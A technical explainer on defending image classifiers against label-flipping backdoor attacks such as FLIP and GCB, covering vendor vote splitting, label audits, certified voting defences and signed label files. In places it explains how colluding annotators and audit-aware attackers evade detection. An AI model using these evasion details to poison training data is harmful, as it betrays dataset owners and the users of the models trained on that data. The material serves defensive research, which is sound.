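Adding votes doesn't protect against a vendor that controls all of them, so a buyer worried about its vendor should split the votes between companies. If three vendors each cast one vote on every image, a single dishonest vendor never has a majority. If a dishonest third of the workforce were instead mixed at random into one large pool, with three votes per image, it would hold a majority on 26% of the images.

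Comparing labels from two vendors can reveal a problem but not resolve it. If one vendor flips 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the two label files will differ on those images and on perhaps 800 others where one vendor made an honest mistake. Trusted staff could check all 1,800 images in a few days. On ImageNet's training set, if each vendor had an error rate of 11%, the files could differ on more than 200,000 images, and the buyer would probably have to limit checks to the classes where a mistake would do the most harm.

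However, separate companies are not always independent. The groups that AlgorithmWatch observed sold accounts on several platforms, so the same person could supply two vendors' labels for the same image. The contract should require vendors to disclose subcontractors and any use of AI, although a buyer will have trouble enforcing either requirement.

The buyer should also assign the images, or at least supply the random order, and keep annotators from choosing or skipping tasks freely. Written instructions need the same care as the labels, and keeping a dated copy of each version lets the buyer tell later which rule the annotators were following.

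Finally, besides the merged labels, the buyer should ask for every annotator's raw votes, each with a time and a stable account number. In the earlier example, colluders make up a tenth of the workforce and want to change 1,000 labels. With three votes per image, they win on 28 images but cast a lone "deer" vote against two "truck" votes on about 243 others. Those failed attempts don't appear in the merged file, but the raw votes show a small group of accounts repeatedly making the same unusual mistake. If the colluders can compare their assignments, they can avoid this by lying only where they have a majority, but then the same accounts will repeatedly outvote honest annotators together. Raw votes also let the buyer remove a suspicious account later and recount without paying for the whole dataset again.

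Monitoring workers more closely may bring legal trouble. In October 2026, the European privacy group Noyb moved to file complaints against Scale AI over how Outlier tracks its 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026). Comparing workers' votes requires much less information about them than tracking how they work, though account numbers and times can still count as personal data.

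## Auditing labels before training: a 2026 test of competing methods

A team that has bought 50,000 labels and can't recheck them all can run a label audit before the final training run. A program gives each label a suspicion score, and the team deletes or corrects the labels with the highest scores. An audit could detect the wrong labels FLIP produces, because a truck labelled "deer" still looks like a truck.

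Most audits first turn each image into features, a list of numbers from inside a neural network. Similar images should have similar features. Audits differ in which network supplies the features and how they compute the score. In October 2026, Dey and Islam tested these two choices separately.

### Comparing a label with similar images

The neighbour test finds the k images whose features are most like those of the image in question, and counts how many of them have a different label:

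neighbour score = (neighbours with a different label) ÷ k

Suppose k is 20, and an image of a truck mislabelled "deer" has 17 neighbours labelled "truck", one labelled "car" and two labelled "deer". Its score is 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9. Dey and Islam delete every image that scores above 0.5, because most of its neighbours have a different label.

The class-average test compares an image with whole classes. For each class c, the audit averages the features of all images with that label and scales the result to length 1. Write μ_c for this average and f for the image's own features, also scaled to length 1. Then

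class-average score = (largest value of f · μ_c over all classes) − f · μ_label

Suppose each image has only two features, the truck average is (1, 0) and the deer average is (0, 1). A truck image with features (0.96, 0.28) scores 0 if its label is "truck" and 0.96 − 0.28 = 0.68 if its label is "deer".

The averages come from the same untrusted labels, so wrong labels distort them. If the "deer" class consists of four real deer at (0, 1) and this truck, its average moves to about (0.22, 0.98) and the truck's score falls to 0.48. Dey and Islam correct for this by leaving out the 20% of each class furthest from the average, then recomputing it. In the example, this leaves the truck out of the average, and its score returns to 0.68.

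### Using a classifier's answers

Another way to audit untrusted labels is to train a classifier on them and examine its predictions. The simplest score is the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the label. A wrong label should have a high loss because it conflicts with what the classifier has learned from similar images. The difference in loss between wrong and correct labels shrinks if the classifier trains long enough to memorise the wrong ones.

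Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, avoid this memorisation. They train a classifier on some of the images and use it to predict the others, and repeat this until every image has probabilities from a classifier that never trained on it. For each class they then set a threshold:

threshold for class j = average probability of j among the images labelled j

Confident learning counts an image labelled "deer" as a probable truck if the classifier's probability for truck reaches the truck threshold. If the image reaches the thresholds of several classes, the method picks the most probable of those classes. Suppose the thresholds are 0.9 for deer and 0.4 for truck, and the classifier gives the image 0.50 for deer and 0.45 for truck. Confident learning counts it as a mislabelled truck, even though the classifier's top answer is "deer", because the classifier is usually much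 surer about deer.

Adding up these cases gives an estimate of how often images of each class have another class's label. On ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labeled "projectile". They also prove that the method finds every error under certain conditions, one of which is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This assumption is reasonable for annotators who confuse leopards with jaguars. FLIP chooses individual images to mislabel, so the proof doesn't cover it.

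### Searching a class for a hidden group

Other methods use the features of a model trained on the untrusted data to look for an attacker's images. They search each class for a group of images whose features differ from the rest, and don't check whether individual labels fit their images.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) is based on the observation that a backdoored network can classify one image as "deer" because it detects the animal and another, of a truck, because it detects the trigger. Activation clustering therefore splits each class's features into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspicious.

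Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for the direction v in which a class's features vary most. Each image then gets the score

spectral score = ((features − class average) · v)²

If the attacker's images lie far from the rest, they stretch the class in their own direction and get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate the two groups if

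(distance between the groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

where ε is the attacker's share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. With σ at 1 and a share of 5%, the averages must be at least 11 apart. With a share of 20%, roughly the share of wrong labels in the "deer" class in FLIP's truck attack, they must be at least 5.5 apart. The method may still work at smaller distances, but without a guarantee.

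Real features often vary widely for harmless reasons, such as lighting or pose, which can hide the attacker's group. SPECTRE (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) rescales the features first. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the attacker's images sit 5 units away in the second. The spectral method would probably follow the first direction and miss them. If SPECTRE divides each direction by its standard deviation, the ordinary images vary equally in both, and the attacker's images stand out at five standard deviations.

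The attacker's images would distort an ordinary estimate of the average and the spread, so SPECTRE uses estimates designed to tolerate a limited share of bad data. Its final score combines an image's overall distance from the average with its distance along the most stretched directions. In one test by Hayase and colleagues with 500 altered images, deleting by overall distance left three of the 500 in the training set, deleting by the single most stretched direction left 118, and deleting by the combined score left none.

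SPECTRE deletes 1.5 times as many images as the attacker is thought to have poisoned. An owner who doesn't know how many images were poisoned has to guess.

### FLIP's own defence test

The three search methods were built for attacks that put a trigger in the training images, which FLIP doesn't do. Jha and colleagues tested them against FLIP on CIFAR-10. The table shows attack success after the defence deleted the examples it flagged and the owner retrained the model.

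| Trigger and number of flips | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal, 500 | 87.2% | 84.8% | 85.3% | 0.2% |
| Sinusoidal, 1,000 | 99.4% | 96.3% | 98.4% | 1.3% |
| Sinusoidal, 1,500 | 99.8% | 86.3% | 79.4% | 1.7% |
| Corner patches, 500 | 99.6% | 95.9% | 96.8% | 0.3% |
| Corner patches, 1,500 | 99.9% | 96.4% | 98.3% | 3.4% |
| Three pixels, 1,500 | 29.9% | 30.4% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

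SPECTRE stopped the attack with every trigger. With the sinusoidal trigger and 1,500 flips, it also raised clean accuracy from 89.87% to 91.47%, because removing wrong labels helps the classifier in general. The two simpler methods did little against the sinusoidal trigger and the corner patches. Jha and colleagues recommend SPECTRE even to owners who trust their images, but they don't report how much of the training set it deleted.

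### The same test on different features

Dey and Islam suspected that the choice of features mattered more than the choice of score. A model trained on FLIP's labels has learned to treat the mislabelled dogs as cats, so its features may be a poor place to look for mislabelled dogs. To check, they ran identical tests on features from four networks:

- a ResNet-32 trained on FLIP's labels
- a ResNet-32 trained the same way on the correct labels
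- a small version of DINOv2, a public encoder that learned from images without labels
- a larger version of DINOv2

Both DINOv2 encoders were frozen, so no CIFAR-10 label affected their features. The network trained on correct labels was only a control, since an owner who had correct labels wouldn't need an audit.

The test measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The test also used AUPRC, or average precision, which is computed by going down the list from the most suspicious label, noting at each wrong label what share of the list so far is wrong, and averaging these shares. With 3% of labels wrong, guessing gives an AUPRC of about 0.03. The table shows results for the attack that makes the classifier label dogs as cats.

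| Source of the features | Neighbour test, AUROC | Neighbour test, AUPRC | Class-average test, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, FLIP's labels | 0.546 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Small DINOv2 | 0.967 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Larger DINOv2 | – | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-32, correct labels | 0.995 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Both tests do little better than guessing when they use the poisoned model's features. During training, the network adjusts its features to fit the labels, which moves a dog labelled "cat" in among the cats. Most of the dog's neighbours are then also labelled "cat", so the audit finds nothing wrong. A frozen encoder leaves the dog among other dogs, whose labels differ from its own.

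In the control, a ResNet-32 trained on correct labels gave the best results of all. The damage must therefore come from fitting the wrong labels, not from the ResNet-32 having bad features for this purpose.

The poisoned model's training loss separates wrong labels from correct ones slightly better than its features do, with an AUROC of 0.757 on the dog attack and 0.893 on the truck attack. But to catch 90% of the wrong labels in the truck attack, an owner using the loss would also have to delete 14,382 correctly labelled images, compared with 69 for the class-average test on the small DINOv2.

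A frozen encoder helps only audits that compare an image with its label. Dey and Islam also tried activation clustering, which ignores the labels inside a class and looks for a separate group of images. When they ran it on DINOv2 features, its AUROC within the "cat" class fell from 0.903 to 0.122, far worse than guessing. The poisoned model forms a separate group when it learns the backdoor, but DINOv2 never learned the backdoor, so its features are unlikely to separate those images.

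### What each audit deleted and how much of the attack survived

Detection scores don't measure whether the final model is safe, so Dey and Islam deleted the suspicious images and trained a new ResNet-32 on the rest. The table gives averages over three training runs, with 1,500 flipped labels and the sinusoidal trigger. The class-average audit used the small DINOv2.

| Attack | Audit | Images deleted (of 50,000) | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
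|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| Truck to deer | Class average | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog to cat | Class average | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

In the truck attack, both audits remove the backdoor, but SPECTRE deletes more than three times as many images. The class-average audit also recovers almost all the accuracy lost to the attack, bringing it close to the 92.57% of a model trained on correct labels. In the dog attack, the class-average audit leaves about a quarter of the attack, and SPECTRE leaves half. The same audit left 24.6% attack success for cars classified as trucks and 24.4% for cats classified as dogs.

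The comparison may overstate how many correctly labelled images SPECTRE deletes. The original procedure, by Hayase and colleagues, first tries to identify the target class and then deletes images only from that class. Dey and Islam deleted a fifth of every class, reasoning that an owner doesn't know the target. When they gave SPECTRE the target class in the dog attack, it caught 82.8% of the wrong labels and deleted 1,739 correctly labelled images. The class-average audit caught 90.0% and deleted 2,082, so the two methods lost about as many correctly labelled images for each wrong label caught. Dey and Islam don't report whether the original procedure would have identified the right class.

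The frozen encoder also saves computing time. Extracting features with the small DINOv2 took 278 seconds, compared with 3,372 seconds for one training run, and scoring all 50,000 labels took less than a tenth of a second. Including the final training, the class-average audit took as long as 1.08 training runs. SPECTRE took as long as 2.00, because it searches a model that the owner must first train on the untrusted labels.

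Attacks are harder to detect when they involve similar classes. Dey and Islam counted how many images of one class could be given another class's label and still match the labels of at least half of their neighbours. No trucks could be relabelled as deer this way, but 265 dogs could be relabelled as cats, 82 cats as dogs and 72 cars as trucks. Similar classes also cause trouble for other audits. Smutny (2025) trained a network to recognise only handwritten 4s, and it was more confident about 1s and 9s.

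The count doesn't predict how much of an attack will survive, because pairs with 72 and 265 such images ended with almost the same attack success. It may separate pairs where the audit fully works from pairs where it doesn't, but of the 29 pairs with a count of zero, among CIFAR-10's 90 ordered pairs of classes, Dey and Islam trained models only for truck to deer. The three harder pairs are among the four with the highest counts, so most other pairs would probably turn out better than a quarter. The owner of a suspect dataset can't compute the count, because that requires the correct labels.

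### Why a better detection score did not mean a safer model

Dey and Islam also ran confident learning on the small DINOv2's features and used it to delete the same number of images as the class-average audit. In the dog attack, confident learning had the higher AUROC, 0.959 compared with 0.951. But the model trained on the images it kept had an attack success rate of 67.3%, compared with 25.7% for the class-average audit. (The 24.30% given above for the same audit comes from a separate comparison.) In the truck attack, the attack success rate was 51.3% with confident learning and 0.2% with the class-average audit.

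AUROC depends on the whole ranking of 50,000 labels, but an owner deletes only the top few thousand. Suppose 1,500 labels are wrong. One audit ranks 1,000 of them at the top and scatters the other 500 at random through the rest of the list, for an AUROC of about 0.83. A second audit ranks 3,000 correct labels at the top, followed by all 1,500 wrong ones, for an AUROC of about 0.94. If the owner deletes the top 3,000 labels, the first audit removes more than 1,000 wrong labels and the second removes none.

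AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the list, and here it ranked the two audits correctly, at 0.727 for the class average and 0.353 for confident learning. Dey and Islam argue that it can mislead too, because a finer version of the neighbour test had the better AUPRC in the dog attack but left 56.9% attack success, compared with 53.6% for the plain version. This evidence is much weaker, since the three-point difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, while the gap between confident learning and the class average is over 40 points.

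An audit should therefore be judged by the model trained on the audited labels. Researchers can do this easily because they planted the backdoor and know the trigger. An owner who suspects a label file doesn't know the trigger, so they can't measure attack success. They can still try the audit on a similar dataset with labels they trust by flipping some of the labels with FLIP, running the audit, retraining, and testing the resulting model with the known trigger.

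Few studies of label errors test against an attacker who chose which labels to change. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.995 on CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels changed at random, and 0.912 on human annotators' mistakes in CIFAR-100. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares its method with ten others, mainly by how well they find wrong labels. These measures are sensible for ordinary mistakes, but neither set of results involves such an attacker. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, finds that many tests use outdated attacks and easy datasets, and concludes that the field may substantially overestimate how well its defences work.

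### When catching more wrong labels stopped helping

In a further test on dogs and cats, Dey and Islam used two audits that each deleted 5% of the training set. One caught 45.0% of the wrong labels and the other caught 28.4%. After retraining, attack success was 22.2% and 24.2% respectively, a difference too small to establish with three training runs.

Apparently, the remaining wrong labels were enough to preserve most of the backdoor. Similarly, in FLIP's own results, 1,000 flipped labels work almost as well as 1,500. An owner who keeps deleting may therefore lose many good images for little extra protection. But the test covered one pair of classes and an attack that had already adapted to the audit, and deletion did remove the backdoor in the truck attack. Dey and Islam suggest correcting suspicious labels or giving them less weight in training instead of deleting the images, but they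 haven't tested either approach.

### Where the audit may fail

The results in the tables assume that the attacker doesn't know about the audit. An attacker who does can avoid labels that would look suspicious, and any audit then catches less. The class-average test, which had been the best, declined most and missed almost all of the wrong labels. Avoiding suspicious labels also leaves the attacker with fewer images to use, which in these tests cut the attack's success to roughly 30% or less before the owner deleted anything. A more thorough attacker might do better, and only certified defences, which mathematically limit the effect of a given number of wrong labels, avoid this uncertainty.

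Dey and Islam used one dataset, one network design, one working trigger and one number of flips. The dataset also suited the encoder. DINOv2 learned from web photographs much like those in CIFAR-10, and a vote among the nearest neighbours in its features classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. DINOv2 may not place medical scans or satellite pictures of the same class close together, and both the neighbour test and the class-average test would then work less well. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment on such images.

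Large datasets are also harder to audit. Fewer than 1% of CIFAR-10's original labels are wrong, so most of the suspicious labels in this experiment came from the attacker. Ordinary mistakes are much more common in ImageNet, so an owner who deleted only a few thousand images might remove hardly any of the attacker's labels.

It is also unknown how well the class-average audit would work against GCB. A frozen encoder should still place an image of a truck near other truck images, whatever its label. But GCB can work with 45 wrong labels, and an audit would have to catch most of them.

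### SAGE and small verified sets

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a few images that an expert has examined closely, whereas the audits so far start with no labels that the owner knows to be right. Its default set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images, with two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two that the expert has confirmed as poisoned. Earlier defences often assumed 100 to 10,000 verified clean images, which are expensive to get.

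SAGE uses an encoder trained on CIFAR-100 and compares every other training image with the 22. Write s for the similarity between an image and a verified one, τ for a number that sets how much the closest matches count, and g for the expert's verdict, 1 for poisoned and 0 for clean. Then

poison score = Σ exp(τ × s) × g ÷ Σ exp(τ × s)

with both sums over the verified images. SAGE deletes an image if its score is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones. Its score is about 0.83, and SAGE deletes it. If its similarity to the clean images were 0.8, the score would be about 0.27 and the image would stay.

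Han and colleagues tested SAGE against clean-label attacks. In the first group of tests, on CIFAR-10, the attacker altered 500 images to make the model misclassify one picture. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and deleted 769 to 995 images, at most 2% of the training set. The attack then succeeded in at most 5% of trials, compared with up to 100% without a defence. Clean accuracy fell by as much as 5.1 points. EPIC, an existing defence, protected about as well against one of these attacks but deleted about 20,000 images.

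The next table gives attack success for four clean-label backdoors, again on CIFAR-10.

| Backdoor | No defence | SAGE | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 12.4% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.6% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 56.1% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 76.1% |

SAGE lowered the success rate of all four attacks and kept clean accuracy above 92%, but three of the attacks still worked on more than a quarter of triggered images. SPECTRE had stopped FLIP but barely affected Wicked-BadNets, so success against one kind of poisoning is little evidence of success against another.

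SAGE wrongly deleted about 180 to 220 clean images when the verified clean examples covered every class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they were drawn at random, apparently because a class with no verified example is easy to mistake for poison. Han and colleagues assume that the expert makes no mistakes, and they haven't tested what happens if a poisoned image gets into the clean group.

SAGE probably can't detect flipped labels in its present form, because its score depends only on the image. Two copies of the same truck image, one labelled "truck" and the other "deer", would get the same score. Verified images can help a label audit in another way, by showing what scores correct labels normally get. Dey and Islam used 1,000 trusted images to set the neighbour test's threshold for the dog attack. When they allowed 5% of correct labels to be flagged, the test caught 81.9% of the wrong labels, compared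 with 67.7% at the fixed threshold of 0.5. When they allowed only 2%, it caught 38.8%.

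## Guarantees against a limited number of changed labels: Deep Partition Aggregation

Unlike a label audit, which researchers can test only against attacks they know, a certified defence limits what any attacker can do with a given number of wrong labels. Write f(x; Y) for the answer that a classifier trained on the label list Y gives on a test image x. A certificate of size r guarantees that

f(x; Y′) = f(x; Y) for every label list Y′ that differs from Y in at most r places

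The guarantee covers any attack that stays within the limit on changed labels, including FLIP, GCB and attacks that nobody has invented yet. It holds even if the attacker knows everything about the images and the training method.

An owner can compute the certificate from the labels they received. If a vendor changed at most r of them, the honest list is one of the lists Y′, so the classifier gives the same answer as it would with honest labels. The vendor's ordinary mistakes don't count towards r, because they are in the honest list too. But the owner has to assume a limit on the number of changed labels, since they can't learn that number from the certificate.

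The guaranteed answer can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy at r, the share of test images that are classified correctly and have a certificate of at least r.

### One part of the labels, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get such guarantees from a vote. Their general method, DPA, covers attackers who add, remove or alter training images. A second version, SS-DPA, covers attackers who change only labels, and works as follows:

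1. Sort the training images by their pixel values, ignoring the labels, and deal them out in turn into k parts, like cards.
2. Train an encoder on all the images without any labels.
3. For each part, train a classifier on the encoder's features, using only the labels in that part.
4. Let all k classifiers vote on each new image. In a tie, the class that comes first in the class list wins.

Changing an image's label can't move the image to another part, so each changed label affects only one classifier, and so one vote. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi fix the random seeds and the order of the images. A classifier whose training labels are unchanged then comes out exactly the same.

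Using the trusted images makes the method much more accurate. In the general method, each classifier learns only from the images in its own part, which is about 50 images when CIFAR-10 is split into 1,000 parts. Those classifiers were right only 23.2% of the time on average. With features learned from all 50,000 images, they were right 75.8% of the time, and the accuracy of the vote rose from 44.5% to 89.0%.

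Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote on a picture, with 600 votes for truck, 250 for deer and the rest spread over other classes. The most an attacker can achieve with one changed label is to turn a truck vote into a deer vote, which narrows the gap of 350 by 2. After 174 changes, truck still leads by 426 to 424. One more change makes it 425 each, and deer wins the tie because it comes before truck in CIFAR-10's class list. The certificate is therefore 174. In general,

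r = (winner's votes − rival's votes − t) ÷ 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The owner computes this for every rival class and takes the smallest result.

The calculation assumes that one wrong label is always enough to switch a classifier's vote to the class the attacker wants. Many classifiers probably need more than one, so the attacker may have to change well over 174 labels.

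### Published certificates and the known attacks

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for label changes. The median certificate is the number of changed labels at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Parts | Median certificate | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 25 | 90.89% | 89.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 124 | 90.33% | 86.25% |
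| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 392 | 89.02% | 75.83% |
| German traffic signs | 400 | 176 | 95.80% | 83.60% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 645 | 93.90% | 57.65% |

On CIFAR-10, 392 labels are about 0.8% of the training set. FLIP's main attacks change 1,000 to 1,500 labels, but 1,000 parts can certify at most 500 changes. Even if every classifier agrees at first, an attacker who changes half of the classifiers' votes can change the result. Certifying 1,500 changes would take at least 3,000 parts, with about 17 labels in each. However, some attacks are small enough for the published certificates to cover. FLIP needed only 300 wrong labels with the corner patches, and GCB needed 45.

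Splitting the labels into more parts lowers accuracy somewhat, though on CIFAR-10 the vote's accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points between 50 parts and 1,000. It also takes more computing time. At Levine and Feizi's rate of 0.33 minutes per part, training on 1,000 parts takes about five and a half hours on one graphics processor, plus the time to train the encoder. An owner with several processors can train on the parts in parallel.

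Having many classes is a bigger obstacle. If an owner split ImageNet's 1.2 million labels into 1,000 parts, each part would have only about one label per class. The certificate still couldn't cover more than 500 changed labels, or 0.04% of the total.

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy can fall sharply when each classifier has few labels. The task was to classify documents in a linked network. With 80 parts, each classifier had about ten labels for seven classes, and accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single model. Gosch and colleagues then let each classifier label more documents itself, starting only from its own part's labels, so that a changed label still affected only one vote. This brought accuracy back to roughly 70% to 80%. This self-labelling relies on linked documents usually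 belonging to the same class. Photographs have no such links, although Gosch and colleagues think self-labelling could help with other kinds of data.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger certificates than DPA by using each training example in several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to answer accurately, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If that is right, DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when it uses the learner that needs the fewest examples. Better encoders, which let a classifier learn from fewer labels, would then be the main way to get larger certificates.

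### A trigger added at test time

A certificate applies to one exact image. A certificate of 392 for a photograph of a truck doesn't cover the same photograph with a trigger added, because the classifiers vote again on the altered image. The altered image has its own certificate, however. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting defences therefore also protect against backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data.

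Suppose an attacker changes 45 labels, as GCB can. If classifiers trained on the honest labels would vote 600 to 250 that a triggered truck is a truck, the attack must fail. If the trigger alone narrowed that vote to 460 against 380, the certificate would cover only 39 changed labels, and the attack might succeed. The published medians come from ordinary test images, so they don't show which case is typical for triggered images. GCB redraws the entire image, which could narrow the vote considerably.

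An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this in advance, but can compute a certificate for each picture the deployed classifier receives. Pictures with small certificates could go to a person for checking. If a triggered picture has a large certificate but is still misclassified, classifiers trained on honest labels would have made the same mistake. The trigger then works without poisoning, as the ADBA trigger does on CIFAR-10, so cleaning the labels wouldn't help.

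In another respect, the published figures are too pessimistic about backdoors. They assume the attacker can choose a different set of labels to change for each test image, while a real attacker has to deliver one label file that works on many triggered images. Levine and Feizi's experiments came three years before FLIP, so they don't show how many flips FLIP would need to overcome the vote.

### Random noise in the labels

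A few months before DPA, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, published the first guarantee of this kind for individual predictions. Imagine flipping every training label at random with probability q, training a classifier, recording its answer on the test image, and repeating this endlessly. The final answer is the class that wins most often. A few deliberate flips make little difference among so many random ones, so a large majority is hard to overturn. With two classes, if p is the winning class's share of the runs, the answer can't change as long as

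r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) ÷ (2(1 − 2q) × log(q ÷ (1 − q)))

For p = 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.9 when q is 0.1, which is too small to certify one flip. When q is 0.4, it is 19.9, which is enough to certify 19 flips. More noise therefore gives larger certificates for the same p, but it also makes the classes harder to learn, so p usually falls.

At q = 0.4, a certificate of 175 would require the losing class to win at most about once in eight trillion runs, a rate too low to check by training classifiers. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of an image's features, and calculate a bound on p directly. This takes little more computation than ordinary classification.

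On a two-class ImageNet task, the method kept 81.3% certified accuracy against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to less than 1%. It was weaker on tasks with ten classes. Levine and Feizi report that its median certificate on CIFAR-10 covers 175 label changes, less than half as many as their own method's, and that its ordinary accuracy on MNIST is below 60%.

### Exact certificates for very wide networks

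DPA and label smoothing give only lower bounds. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) computes an exact certificate, which gives the true limit, by solving the two-level problem that FLIP avoids.

Sabanayagam and colleagues use the fact that an extremely wide network, trained with a suitable loss, behaves like a support vector machine. A support vector machine is an older type of classifier whose best solutions satisfy known equations and inequalities. They add these conditions to the search for harmful labels, which turns the two levels into one problem that standard optimisation software can solve. Solving time can grow exponentially with the number of labels, so most of their tests used graphs with only 10 labelled items per class.

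They also computed collective certificates, which count how many predictions stay the same when the attacker must use the same changed labels against all of them. On one set of linked documents with a fifth of the labels changed, they could not certify any individual prediction of any graph network, but the collective certificate guaranteed that more than 40% of the predictions would stay the same in each network they compared. Certificates for individual images may therefore greatly understate protection against backdoors.

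Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) extended exact certificates to all of CIFAR-10 in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. They restricted the model so strongly that every training image gets the same weight. With two classes, the model then adds the test image's similarities to the training images in one class and subtracts its similarities to those in the other.

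Suppose four training images contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the winning side, for a total of 10. Changing a label reverses the sign of its contribution. If the attacker changes the first image's label, the total falls to 2, and if they also change the second, it falls to −4. No single change is enough, so the attacker needs two and the certificate is exactly 1. The attacker's best strategy is always to change the labels with the largest contributions first, so the certificate is fast to compute even for 50,000 labels.

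Without splitting the data, this method certified some CIFAR-10 test images against as many as 1,000 changed labels, a budget at which FLIP works almost every time. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combined it with voting, so that they could count how many changes each classifier really needs instead of assuming one. With one type of classifier, 10 parts gave a median certificate of 219 changes, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. Splitting the data very finely is therefore not always the best choice. (The 219 isn't comparable with Levine and Feizi's 392, because the classifiers differ and this median covers only correctly classified images.)

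These guarantees are exact only for infinitely wide networks. A real network approximates them more closely as its width grows, but the certificate doesn't strictly apply to it. Mohgaonkar and colleagues call the restricted model's accuracy competitive, while Gosch and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Mohgaonkar paper, list lost accuracy among the method's drawbacks. In November 2026, Gosch and colleagues still described splitting and voting as the most effective approach for images.

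### How few changes can flip one prediction

Certificates show how many changes a prediction can withstand. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, also look for the smallest number of changes that could overturn it. Their attacker wants one particular test item to be misclassified, uses no trigger, and can change only labels. The attacker knows the victim will train a linear classifier, but not how they will train it. Gupta and colleagues prove that finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, which means no known method can do it quickly for every large dataset.

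They therefore compute a range. To find the upper end, they add many copies of the test item to the training set with the label the attacker wants, and train a classifier. If it gives the test item that label, they count the original training labels it disagrees with. An attacker who changed exactly those labels would make all the training labels match the classifier's predictions. To find the lower end, they split the data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results.

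In one case, changing two labels among about 1,400 handwritten digits was enough for a linear classifier to fit the data and classify a 0 as a 4. Across 15 datasets, the upper end averaged between about 1% and 31% of the training labels. But the victim's training may not produce the classifier the attacker intended. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels and retrained, the attack worked only 17% of the time on the digits and 98% of the time on pictures of pullovers and shirts.

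The lower ends are too small to guarantee much. For the pullovers and shirts, the average range was 0.01 to 1,390 changed labels out of 10,800.

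## Checking a downloaded model or label file: signatures, records and trojan scans

A certificate protects an owner only if the attacker changed no more labels than the owner assumed. Good records make that assumption easier to defend because they narrow down who could have changed a label and when. When a team receives a label file or a teacher model, signatures help it check whether this is the file the supplier released, provenance records help it learn who made the file and from what, and tests and scans help it check whether the file behaves as the supplier claims. The team needs all three because passing one check doesn't settle the others. For example, a correctly signed label file can still contain many wrong labels.

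### Signing a label file

A buyer can compute the hash (a short fingerprint) of the delivered label file and compare it with the hash the vendor announced. Changing a single label from "truck" to "deer" changes the hash completely, and for a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

The comparison is worthless if an intruder can replace both the file and the announced hash. A digital signature closes this gap. The vendor keeps a private key secret, publishes a matching public key, and computes

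signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature matches the file. Only someone with the private key can make a valid signature for a different file.

A useful label file has one row per image, with the image's hash, the label, the annotator's account number and the time. Labels usually refer to images by file name, so an intruder who swaps the names of a truck picture and a deer picture mislabels both without changing the label file. If the signed label file includes the image hashes, the swapped pictures no longer match their rows.

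| What happens | Does checking the signed list reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An intruder edits a label in storage after signing | Yes |
| An intruder swaps two image files | Yes, if the list includes image hashes |
| An annotator labels a truck "deer" before signing | No |
| The vendor changes 1,000 labels and then signs | No |
| An intruder steals the private key and signs a new file | No |
| Someone delivers an old signed version with known errors | Only if the buyer also checks the version |
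| The training program changes labels in memory | No |

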